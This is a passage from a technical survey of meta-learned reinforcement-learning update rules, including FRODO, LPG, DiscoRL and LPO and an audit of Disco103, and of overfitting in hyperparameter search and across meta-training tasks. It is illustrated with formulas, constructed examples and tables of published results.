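In a small game called Catch, a pellet falls down a grid and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row to catch it, for a final reward of 1 or −1. The target network received only three steps of experience at a time, which is too few to play perfectly by looking ahead. FRODO still reached a perfect average score over ten runs. The network had learned to bootstrap from the agent's value predictions, which were among its inputs.

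Xu and colleagues trained FRODO separately on each of 57 Atari games for 16 billion frames. It learned more slowly at first than IMPALA, a strong hand-designed algorithm, but finished with a higher median score. The method still relied heavily on human knowledge. Its outer loss was IMPALA's, which already contains a bootstrapped target. They also added a penalty when successive learned targets failed to satisfy $g_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma g_{t+1}$, a property of most hand-designed targets. In tests on eight of the games, removing the penalty or making it ten times stronger significantly reduced performance.

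The FRODO paper also tested a network that output the loss itself, as in the work of Bechtle and colleagues, and it did poorly on all of the same eight games. The paper's explanation is that predictions can settle at a learned target, while a learned loss can push them away without limit. An outer loop that restarts its agents can recover from this, but FRODO can't because it has only one agent.

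### Learning what to predict

FRODO's agent still predicts a value, which is a human idea. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left the choice of prediction to the outer loop as well. Their agent outputs a policy and a vector $y(s)$ of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. The update rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a recurrent network that reads the agent's experience from the last step to the first, so that information about later rewards can reach earlier steps. At each step it takes in the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability that the agent gave to its action, and $y$ for the current and next states. It puts out a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$. The agent then moves its parameters in the direction

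$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\,\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;-\; c\,\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\big]$$

The first term raises the probability of the chosen action if $\hat\pi$ is positive and lowers it if $\hat\pi$ is negative. The second term, weighted by $c$, moves $y$ closer to $\hat y$, with $D_{\text{KL}}$ measuring the distance between the two distributions. The rule never receives the observation or the identity of the action, so it can train agents in environments with quite different screens and controls.

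This is a hard search problem because $y$ has no effect on behaviour until the rule has learned to use it, so meta-training has to find a useful prediction and a use for it at the same time. Meta-training was unstable unless the researchers penalised large updates and overconfident predictions. They also had to let the learning rate vary between environments, because all the environments share one rule. If the learning rate is too high in one environment and too low in another, the two meta-gradients push the size of $\hat\pi$ in opposite directions.

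Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small grids with objects to collect and chains in which the first action decides a much later reward. On most of these it beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm. A variant with an ordinary value function, which learned only the policy update, did much worse than LPG. The 30 numbers in $y$ contained roughly the same information as a value function. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as accurately as temporal-difference learning had estimated them, and it could also recover values for lower discount factors, which a single value cannot supply. But LPG's predictions are not guaranteed to converge. In tests on grid worlds, two random starting points for $y$ led to nearly the same result, but this does not show that the predictions would converge in other environments.

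The researchers then used LPG to train agents on Atari games, which are far more complex than the environments used in its meta-training. The agents beat human scores on 14 games. LPG performed worse than A2C overall, and the researchers had to choose its hyperparameters for the new games by hand. But its Atari results improved quickly as they added toy environments to the meta-training. The natural next step was to meta-train on hard environments.

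### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), uses a "meta-network" to define the loss for an agent's policy and predictions. The meta-network takes in the agent's outputs, rewards and episode endings over a stretch of experience, and produces targets. The agent then updates its parameters to move its outputs closer to those targets. LPG gives one number for the action taken, whereas DiscoRL gives a complete target distribution over actions.

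The agent has two sets of predictions with no fixed meaning, one that depends on the state and one that depends on the state and a possible action. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it also has two outputs whose meanings people chose, a conventional action value and an auxiliary prediction of the policy. People also designed the agent's architecture and the distance measure between outputs and targets. So the outer loop discovered much of the algorithm, but not all of it.

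The meta-network starts with random parameters and is useless as an update rule at first. A population of agents, each in its own environment, trains with this one shared network. After a series of updates, the system computes a meta-gradient from each agent's estimated performance and combines these meta-gradients across the population, so a change that helps in one game but hurts in many others tends not to be adopted. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small-scale replication of the procedure, reports that each agent trains for between 20 million and 200 million steps before a new one replaces it. The meta-gradient covers only a short window of that lifetime, so the truncation bias described earlier still applies, but the long lifetimes expose the rule to well-trained agents as well as beginners.

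The team made two update rules, Disco57 and Disco103. They discovered Disco57 on the 57 standard Atari games and tested it on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. They then added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the discovery set to make Disco103. They also tested both rules on three environments that were not used to discover either one: Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores, or about 123,000 core-hours.

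According to the reading notes, Disco57 beat all earlier published rules on Atari and ProcGen and reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 NetHack competition. Disco103 did about as well on Atari and better on the other benchmarks, and it reached human-level play on Crafter. The Atari scores are the weakest evidence of generality, because the outer loop had tuned both rules on those games. ProcGen is a held-out test for Disco57 but not for Disco103, which has three held-out tests left. The improvement from 57 to 103 environments is consistent with LPG's results on toy environments, although the second run also used nearly twice the compute.

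Oh and colleagues found that the discovered predictions carry information about large future rewards and about how random the policy will be in the near future, so they are not just a value function.

How well the rule transfers also depends on the agent. Gaspard trained small agents with Disco103 for 4 million steps on six tasks and compared it with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from the 2010s. DQN had the higher average on four of them, including Breakout and Space Invaders, even though both games are in Disco103's discovery set. The agents were much smaller than those used in discovery, trained far more briefly and read the game's memory instead of its screen. With five agents per task, the averages are rough.

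### A search among rules with a guarantee

LPG and DiscoRL start from random rules, most of which are useless. Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, searched a much smaller space in which every rule provably works, at least in theory. The space comes from a framework called Mirror Learning. Each update picks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\pi_k}(\pi \mid s)\big]$$

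where $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $A$ is the advantage and $D$ is the "drift", a penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$. The drift must never be negative, and at $\pi = \pi_k$ both the drift and its slope must be zero. If these conditions hold, the return never falls from one update to the next, and the policy converges to an optimal one.

In outline, keeping the old policy scores zero, so the best policy must score at least zero. Its average advantage over the old policy is therefore at least as large as its drift penalty, which is never negative. A policy with a non-negative average advantage does not lower the return. The condition on the slope prevents the penalty from stopping progress too early. It makes the penalty flat near the old policy, so if any improvement is available, a small enough step towards it increases the average advantage more than the penalty.

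PPO is one member of this family. Its drift depends on the advantage and on the ratio $\rho = \pi(a \mid s)/\pi_k(a \mid s)$, which measures how much the update has changed an action's probability. Lu and colleagues replaced this drift with a small neural network and built the conditions into its structure. The network is a valid drift for any parameters the outer loop produces, because all its inputs are zero when $\rho = 1$, it has no constant terms, and its last operation sets any value below a tiny threshold to zero.

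They tuned the parameters with evolution strategies, using the return at the end of a complete training run as the outer objective, so there was no truncation. The resulting rule, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), started close to PPO and was trained on a single task, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. Using hyperparameters that people had chosen for PPO, LPO then beat PPO on most of the other simulated robot tasks. A version that started from scratch and was trained on five tasks did much worse than LPO, so starting close to PPO mattered as well as the guarantee.

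LPO is also simple enough to read. Because the network's inputs all derive from two numbers, the researchers could plot it, and they condensed the plot into a formula that performs about as well:

$$D(\rho, A) = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\; x - 2\tanh(x/2)\big), \quad x = (\rho - 1)A & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ \max\big(0,\; x - 0.6\tanh(x/0.6)\big), \quad x = A\log\rho & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

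When an action has an advantage of 1, PPO with a common setting removes all incentive to raise the action's probability once it is 20% above its old value. Under this formula, the incentive fades slowly and is still at 42% of its initial strength when the probability has tripled. When the advantage is −1, PPO stops pushing the probability down once it has fallen by 20%. The formula keeps pushing it down until it is at about 56% of its old value, and pushes it back up if it falls further. Agents trained with the formula keep trying actions that currently look bad, and their policies stay more random than PPO's throughout training.

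Because of this restriction, a poor choice of $\varphi$ by the outer loop can make learning slow, but in theory it can't make the policy worse. The theory assumes exact advantages and an exact maximum at every update, whereas in practice the agent estimates the advantages from samples and takes a few gradient steps. PPO has the same guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't explain why LPO does better. Lu and colleagues warn that LPO may have overfitted to details of the PPO code they built it on.

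But the restriction also rules out most of what made LPG and DiscoRL interesting. The drift controls only how far the policy moves. The advantages come from an ordinary value function, so the outer loop can't learn new quantities to predict, and LPO keeps no information about how training has gone so far.

It also isn't clear that anyone could turn a larger rule into a formula afterwards. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding learned rules, including having a language model write them and automatically fitting formulas to a trained network. Fitting formulas did not scale well to rules with memory or many inputs, and DiscoRL has both.

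### An audit of Disco103

Luo (2026) ran experiments on the released Disco103 rule in an audit published in September 2026, *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*. The audit focused on the meta-network's recurrent state, which carries information from one update to the next over an agent's whole life. This state changes during training even though the rule's parameters are fixed, and it could in principle hold a record of how training has gone.

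Luo intervened on the state in three ways while everything else trained as usual. The first was to reset the state to zero after every update (zeroing). The second was to hold it at the value it had reached by a certain point (freezing). The third was to give a new agent the state from another agent's training (transplanting), and then either let that state change or restore it after every update.

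The first test varied the size of rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the numbers that enter the update, and many algorithms then fail. On Catch, Luo tried seven multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000, with 12 runs each, and counted a multiplier as usable if the agent scored at least 0.8 on a scale where random play gets 0 and perfect play gets 1. Disco103 passed at all seven with its normal state, a range of six orders of magnitude, but only at 1 and above with the state zeroed, a range of three. The interval for the difference ran from two to three orders of magnitude.

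This is good evidence that the state helps Disco103 cope with small rewards on Catch. It doesn't establish the normal rule's full range, because the rule passed at both ends of the range Luo tested. The effect also varied between tasks. In a longer version of Catch, the range was three decades for the normal rule and two with the state zeroed. In a simplified Breakout, zeroing the state didn't change the range.

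The transplants used the smallest multiplier, 0.001, and the largest. At the largest, every condition scored above 0.99. At the smallest, the results differed widely:

| Recurrent state, rewards multiplied by 0.001 | Free to change | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own, fixed after 400 of 2,000 updates | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| From an agent with the same multiplier | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| From an agent with a multiplier of 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
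| Random values | 0.68 | 0.44 |

A frozen state from the wrong scale almost stopped the agent from learning and did worse than random values. When that state could change, the agent partly recovered. The agent's own state was about as useful frozen as it was when it could change, which suggests that it already contained most of the necessary information after the first fifth of training.

But the table also weakens the first result, because it casts doubt on the lower end of the six-decade range. The normal rule scored 0.68 here (interval 0.35 to 0.91), at a multiplier where it had passed the 0.8 threshold in the earlier test. Both tests used the same game and length of training, but ran on different graphics cards.

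The second main finding is that Disco103 outscored DQN after Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions halfway through training on Catch. Disco103's average score over the second half was 0.516 higher, but this may partly reflect DQN's larger replay buffer rather than a better ability to adapt. Both algorithms train partly on stored experience from such a buffer. DQN's held 100,000 steps and the reversal came after 87,000, so at that point everything in it was out of date. Some of the old experience would still have been there when training ended at 174,000 steps.

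| DQN's replay buffer | Disco103's lead after reversed actions | Disco103's lead after moved rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | +0.516 | +0.484 |
| 28,672 steps, to match Disco103 | −0.090 | +0.070 |
| 100,000 steps, emptied at the change | −0.315 | −0.090 |

With matched buffers, DQN adapted slightly better than Disco103 to reversed actions, while Disco103 still adapted slightly better when the reward moved. Most of Disco103's apparent advantage in both cases came from discarding old data sooner, a setting that a person chose rather than one the outer loop learned. Without this control, a reader could easily have credited the learned rule with that advantage.

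Interventions like these can show that a part of the rule matters under stated conditions, and they can rule out a wrong explanation for a good score. However, anyone can work out from LPO's formula how it treats an action whose probability has tripled, whereas every such question about Disco103 needs its own experiment, and the answer may not hold on the next task. The audit also doesn't reveal what the state encodes. Some of the damage from zeroing the state may come from fixing an input that normally changes during training, rather than from the loss of information.

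If a hand-written algorithm failed at small reward scales, its designers could compare the code with what they meant it to do. Disco103 has no specification to check the results against beyond raising the return in 103 environments, which did not include Catch with rewards a thousand times smaller than normal. The audit also covers only one set of released parameters, so another discovery run might produce a rule that uses its memory differently.

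The evidence is also weakest where Disco103 has its best results. Luo tried to extend the audit to full Atari with Pong, but all 30 runs stayed close to the lowest possible score, leaving no competent agent to study. The findings therefore come from small games, and nobody has yet checked whether the state does the same job in large agents that learn from images.

A good score can be misleading when a learned update rule is used in new conditions. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train an agent alongside a partner that was also learning, which had not been part of the rule's discovery. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07. When they paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. The gain had come from the partner and from habits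 that worked only for that pair. With eight times as much training, Disco103 went from trailing a hand-designed multi-agent version of PPO to beating it, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones, so judging by the short runs alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

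## Overfitting to the validation data

Even the simplest outer loop, a search on one dataset for the hyperparameter configuration with the lowest validation error, can produce misleading scores. The validation set is a finite sample, so each configuration's measured error depends partly on chance. The selected configuration is likely to have benefited from chance more than the others.

### Two constructed examples

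Suppose that 100 configurations all have a true error of 20%, and that the search measures each one on 1,000 validation examples. The standard error of each measurement is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 1000}$, or about 1.26 percentage points. If the measurements were independent, the lowest of the 100 would on average fall about 2.5 standard errors below the true error, so the best configuration would appear to have an error of about 16.8%. With 1,000 configurations, the lowest measured error would average about 15.9%, less than one percentage point lower despite ten times as much search. With 100 configurations and 10,000 validation examples, it would average about 19.0%.

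All the configurations here are equally good, so choosing between them does no harm and only the reported score is wrong. But suppose two configurations have true errors of 20% and 21%, and the search measures them on separate sets of 1,000 examples. The measured difference averages 1 percentage point with a standard error of 1.8 points, so the search ranks the worse configuration first about 29% of the time.

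Most searches use the same validation examples for every configuration, which makes both figures less alarming. If the examples are hard, every model's measured error rises and the ranking stays the same. Luck affects the ranking of two models only through examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models made mistakes independently, they would agree (both right or both wrong) on about two-thirds of the examples, but real models agree more often. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Agreement was also high among models from a large random hyperparameter search. The table recalculates both examples for different levels of agreement, with the same level for every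 pair of models.

| Agreement between models | Apparent error of the best of 100 | Chance of ranking 20% and 21% wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| About two-thirds (independent mistakes) | 16.8% | 29% |
| 85% | 17.8% | 21% |
| 95% | 18.7% | 8% |

### Overtuning and the validation gap

The two examples show different problems, a wrong score and a wrong choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave them separate definitions. Write $\varphi_t^*$ for the leader after $t$ trials, meaning the configuration with the lowest validation error so far, and $\text{test}(\varphi)$ for the true error of the model that it produces. Then

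$$\text{gap}_t = \text{test}(\varphi_t^*) - \text{val}(\varphi_t^*)$$

$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\varphi_t^*) - \min_{s \le t} \text{test}(\varphi_s^*)$$

$$\text{relative overtuning}_t = \frac{\text{overtuning}_t}{\text{test}(\varphi_1^*) - \min_{s \le t} \text{test}(\varphi_s^*)}$$

Validation overfitting refers to this gap. Schneider and colleagues call it meta-overfitting, a term that other researchers use for failure on new tasks. Overtuning is how much worse the current leader's true performance is than that of the best earlier leader. Relative overtuning divides this difference by the largest true improvement that any leader had made over the first configuration. A value of 1 means the search has lost all its progress, and a higher value means the current leader is worse than the first configuration.

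In this constructed search, the lead changes hands twice:

| Leader | Validation error | True error | Gap | Overtuning | Relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24% | 25% | 1 point | 0 | – |
| Second | 21% | 22% | 1 point | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 20% | 23% | 3 points | 1 point | 0.33 |

Overtuning can't happen without a gap. A new leader's validation error is never higher than the previous leader's, so if validation errors were exact, its true error would never be higher either. Even a growing gap doesn't always mean overtuning, though. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, the first leader has a validation error of 0.30 and a true error of 0.40, and the next has 0.20 and 0.35. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15, but the second configuration is still better, so switching to it was correct. Overtuning requires the gap to grow by more than the validation error falls, as in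 the last row of the table.

A search can have low overtuning and still find a poor model. A search that tries only one configuration has no overtuning by definition, but a longer search with some overtuning may find a much better model.

### How common overtuning is

Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in the published results of seven earlier studies that had recorded both validation and test scores. Most of the data were tabular (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). The two largest collections covered 176 and 175 datasets, and one of the others covered deep-learning tasks such as image classification. The studies either ran random searches or evaluated a fixed grid of configurations from which a random search could be simulated.

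The researchers left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had improved the test score by less than 0.001, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Calculating relative overtuning for these runs would have meant dividing by a number close to zero. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning and another 10% lost less than a tenth of their possible gain. About 10% lost all their progress or ended up worse than the first configuration.

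That last group is about 6% of all runs, but the share of searches that did harm could be larger, because the exclusion removes searches in which nothing beat the first configuration, and some of these may have moved to a worse one. Noise in the test scores biases the result the other way. The definition uses the lowest test error among all the leaders as the benchmark for the final leader, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below the true error.

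Overtuning also varied widely between the studies, which contributed very different numbers of runs to the pooled figures. There was almost no overtuning in a study of small neural networks on four regression datasets (where the model predicts a number). In two of the tabular studies, more than half the runs had some overtuning, and more than 15% lost everything they had gained.

### Dataset size, metric and search method

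One of those two studies, *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), had run random searches of 500 configurations on ten datasets, systematically varying the model, metric, amount of data and method of validation. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 of these runs. The table shows the model's coefficients as percentage changes, first in the odds that a search has any overtuning and then in the amount of relative overtuning when there is some.

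| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Amount when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | −47% | −34% |
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of one split | −25% | −27% |
| Five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation instead of one split | −38% | −39% |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | +25% | −54% |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | +106% | −20% |
| HEBO instead of random search | +9% | −26% |
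| SMAC3 instead of random search | +21% | −23% |

In 5-fold cross-validation, the search divides the data into five parts and trains five models, validating each on the part it wasn't trained on. Log loss is another name for cross-entropy. ROC AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. HEBO and SMAC3 are Bayesian optimisation programs. The last two rows come from separate runs with 250 configurations and ROC AUC as the metric.

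More data and more thorough validation make overtuning both less common and smaller, as the first constructed example would suggest. Using log loss as the metric makes a small amount of overtuning more common but roughly halves its size. Bayesian optimisation has a similar effect. HEBO also came slightly closer than random search to the best configuration it had tried, while SMAC3 showed no clear difference.

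The type of model mattered even more. The odds of overtuning were five times higher for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, than for a simple linear model. Schneider and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and their statistical model leaves out interactions, such as a metric having a larger effect on small datasets.

### Whether more search makes it worse

Researchers began to worry in the 1990s that tuning could go on too long, but Cawley and Talbot (2010) gave the standard demonstration in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each one to minimise its cross-validation error. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps of tuning and then rose slowly, while the cross-validation error kept falling.

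They then compared two versions of a classifier on 13 real benchmarks. The classifier labels an example by its similarity to the training examples. The simple version has one setting for how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the flexible version has a separate setting for every input feature. The flexible version matches the simple one when all its settings are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. In practice, its test error was significantly higher on most of the benchmarks and significantly lower on only one. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, the flexible version had a better cross-validation score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

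The number of meta-parameters matters as well as the number of trials, because each extra setting gives the outer loop another way to fit chance patterns in the validation data. This is a reason to be cautious about learned losses with thousands of weights, although researchers usually meta-train those on far more than 170 examples.

Later studies disagree about the effect of longer searches. Fabris and Freitas (2019), as summarised by Schneider and colleagues, ran the automated tool Auto-sklearn on 17 datasets. They often found a gap on datasets with 1,000 examples or fewer, but its size had no significant correlation with the number of search steps. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) points out two weaknesses in that study. It ran the tool only once per dataset, and the tool combined several of its best models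 at the end, which tends to reduce the gap.

Schröder and colleagues ran 100 searches of 250 steps on each of 64 datasets, with both random search and Bayesian optimisation (SMAC3). They separated two causes of the gap. One is picking the luckiest of many configurations, which happens in any search. The other, adaptive overfitting, happens when a search uses earlier validation scores to decide what to try next and so moves towards configurations that suit the validation examples. To isolate adaptive overfitting, they averaged the gap over all configurations proposed at a given step, whether or not the search selected them. This average is not expected to change from step to step in random search. With Bayesian optimisation it rose significantly on 25 of 29 datasets with two classes, 16 of 19 with more classes and 3 of 16 regression datasets.

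For the final configurations chosen by Bayesian optimisation, the average gap between validation and test accuracy was 3.3 percentage points on two-class problems and 2.9 on problems with more classes. Larger validation sets reduced the gap less for Bayesian optimisation than for random search. On a census dataset, the gap for Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times that of random search with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times with 5,000. Bayesian optimisation still found better models. In its later steps on the census dataset, the validation score kept improving while the test score levelled off, so the extra search mostly widened the gap.

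Adaptive search is also the greater danger in theory. Mania and colleagues note that if someone chooses $k$ models in advance and tests them on $n$ examples, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. If each choice depends on earlier scores, the worst-case bias is about $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Competitions show little sign of that worst case. On the competition site Kaggle, teams repeatedly submit predictions and receive scores on a public leaderboard, but separate, private data decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined about a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that public ranks predicted private ranks very well. One likely reason is that test sets in machine learning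 typically have at least 10,000 examples, whereas the main experiment of Schröder and colleagues used at most 600 for validation.

Recent experiments also tend to find small effects. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together over 200 steps for every search method, with only minor gaps between them. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and chose configurations by their test scores. This inflated average accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.8 points, and in 35 of 40 combinations of model and dataset the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The rankings barely changed when they tuned every model this way, but when they tuned only one model this way, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. Each search tried only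 30 random configurations, so the results don't cover long adaptive searches.

Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things. More search can widen the gap, as Schröder and colleagues found, without making the chosen model worse. Overtuning seems to level off as the search continues. In Schneider and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of overtuning roughly double over the first 250 configurations and then hardly change over the next 250. The study with almost no overtuning also had by far the longest searches, with 62,208 configurations each. The clearest case of true performance getting worse with longer tuning is still Cawley and Talbot's, which combined tiny datasets with a flexible model.

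### Remedies on a single dataset

Repeated cross-validation has the strongest evidence of benefit. In the table above, five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation cut both the odds and the amount of overtuning by nearly two-fifths, but each configuration takes 25 training runs instead of one. Ordinary cross-validation needs fewer training runs but only partly closes the gap. On the census dataset, 10-fold cross-validation reduced the gap after Bayesian optimisation from 2.2 points to 1.3.

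Another option, which takes less computation, is to draw a new random split into training and validation data for every configuration. This can help even though configurations are no longer compared on the same examples. Nagler and colleagues explain it as a form of hedging. Configurations with similar settings make similar mistakes, so a whole group of good ones can score badly together on a fixed split. With new splits, their scores vary more independently, and at least one of the good ones is likely to score well. Reshuffling helps most when many configurations are nearly as good as the best. It can hurt when the noise is almost the same for every configuration, because that noise would cancel out in comparisons on a fixed split.

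In their experiments, a single reshuffled split led to models about as good as those from standard 5-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation, which already uses every example for validation, and it usually hurt when the metric was log loss and the dataset was small. Schneider and colleagues also found that its effect depends on the setting. For a single split with ROC AUC, reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning by 23% and its amount by 24%, but across all settings it raised both by about 5%. In the setting where it helped, reshuffling chose better models even though it widened the gap by about 0.055 on the ROC AUC scale, so the gap alone would have been a misleading way to judge it.

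Early stopping ends the search when the largest plausible improvement left is smaller than the noise in the validation score. Schneider and colleagues tested such a rule with HEBO and 5-fold cross-validation. It cut the odds of overtuning by 42% and the amount by 24%, but it saves compute more dependably than it improves the final model. The final models were worse than those from the full search nearly as often as they were better, because the rule sometimes stopped the search before it had found a good configuration.

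Holding back a separate selection set, used only to choose among the final candidates, can produce worse models because it leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues report that Lévesque (2018) found this across 118 datasets. Cawley and Talbot warn that anyone who repeats the final evaluation on new splits must also repeat the whole search on each one, or the performance estimate will be too optimistic.

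Another approach restricts the feedback the search gets from each trial. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, replaced the validation score with a single bit that showed only whether a model had beaten the best so far. With fewer possible sequences of feedback, the search has fewer ways to adapt to the validation examples, which limits how far the scores can be wrong. On eight tasks, searches run by language-model agents did at least as well with one bit as with full scores. For 50 trials and 5,000 validation examples, the general bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the error of the seventh model to take the lead is within 4.7 points of its measured value. That margin is wider than the 3.2-point illusion in the first constructed example, but the bound holds for any search strategy.

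## Overfitting to the training tasks

More validation data helps an outer loop choose well for one dataset. But researchers usually want to reuse a learned loss or update rule on other tasks, and they can't estimate how well it will work there from extra data on the old tasks, because each task counts as only one data point for that estimate.

Suppose that a learned optimiser beats a standard one by an amount that varies from task to task, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average advantage over four tasks then has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{4} = 5$ points. A million extra examples per task would barely change that figure, because they only make the four measurements more precise. With 100 tasks, the standard error would be 1 point. For $M$ tasks with $m$ examples each, the variance of the average is

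$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{example}}^2}{Mm}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ is the spread between tasks and $\sigma_{\text{example}}$ is the spread between examples within a task. Only more tasks can reduce the first term. An outer loop that compares thousands of candidates on four tasks will tend to pick one that happens to suit those four. This is task overfitting, and it can occur even if the loop measures performance on each task perfectly.

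### A bound for new tasks

Theorists usually assume that the meta-training tasks and all future tasks are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) credits this set-up to Baxter's work in 2000. Under the same assumption, *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (2017) proves an upper bound on the expected error on a new task.

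Here the meta-parameters $\varphi$ describe a starting distribution over models. The inner loop updates that distribution on each task, and the outer loop chooses a distribution over $\varphi$. If errors range from 0 to 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected error on a new task is at most

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\widehat{\text{err}}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sqrt{\frac{C + C_i + \ln(2Mm_i/\delta)}{2(m_i-1)}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{C + \ln(2M/\delta)}{2(M-1)}}$$

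The first part is the average training error on the $M$ tasks, where task $i$ has $m_i$ examples. $C$ measures how far the outer loop's choice is from one fixed before any data was used, and $C_i$ measures how far the inner loop moves from its starting distribution on task $i$. The second part shrinks with more examples per task, and the third shrinks only with more tasks. The proof applies a standard single-task bound twice, first to the examples within each task and then to the tasks themselves.

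The table shows values at 95% confidence for four million examples divided among different numbers of tasks. These are the lowest possible values because $C$ and $C_i$ are set to zero.

| Tasks | Examples per task | Second part (few examples) | Third part (few tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.049 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.15 | 0.025 |

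With four tasks, the bound guarantees almost nothing, since the error can't exceed 1 anyway. Real learning makes $C$ and $C_i$ positive, which weakens the guarantee further. This is a reason to keep $C$ small in the outer loop. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (2022) derives new meta-learning algorithms from bounds of this kind.

A rule with a weak guarantee can still work well on new tasks, as some rules learned from four tasks have. The bound covers only new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so it doesn't apply when a developer meta-trains an optimiser on small image classifiers and then uses it to train a large language model.

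### Memorising the tasks

In one common form of meta-learning, $\varphi$ is the model's starting parameters, and the inner loop adapts them to a new task using a few labelled examples. This can fail in a way that doesn't show up in meta-training scores.

A model could be meta-trained on four faulty thermometers whose readings are wrong by +1, −2, +3 and −4 degrees. Each task is to predict the true temperature from one thermometer's readings, and the inner loop gets five readings paired with the true temperatures. If the model's input includes the thermometer's serial number, the starting parameters can store all four corrections. The loss is then zero before the inner loop begins, so the inner gradient is zero too, and the outer loop can't lower the loss further by making the model learn from the five examples. Given a fifth thermometer that reads 6 degrees too high, the model starts with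 a wrong correction, and meta-training has not prepared it to find the right one.

Without the serial number, a reading of 20 means 19 degrees on the first thermometer and 22 on the second. No fixed model can fit both, so the outer loop has to use the examples. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) is a standard reference for this problem. Adding more thermometers makes memorisation harder, but adding more readings from the same four won't solve the problem. Developers can check for memorisation by switching off the inner loop. If the scores on the meta-training tasks stay the same, the model has memorised those tasks.

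Learned update rules are less likely to memorise solutions to their training tasks. The LPG rule, for example, can't store the solution to a particular game, because its inputs include neither the observation nor the identity of the action. Many learned optimisers apply the same small network to every parameter of the model they train, which leaves little room for storing solutions. They can still overfit to features their meta-training tasks share, such as a typical gradient size or run length.

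### Compute and structure in learned optimisers

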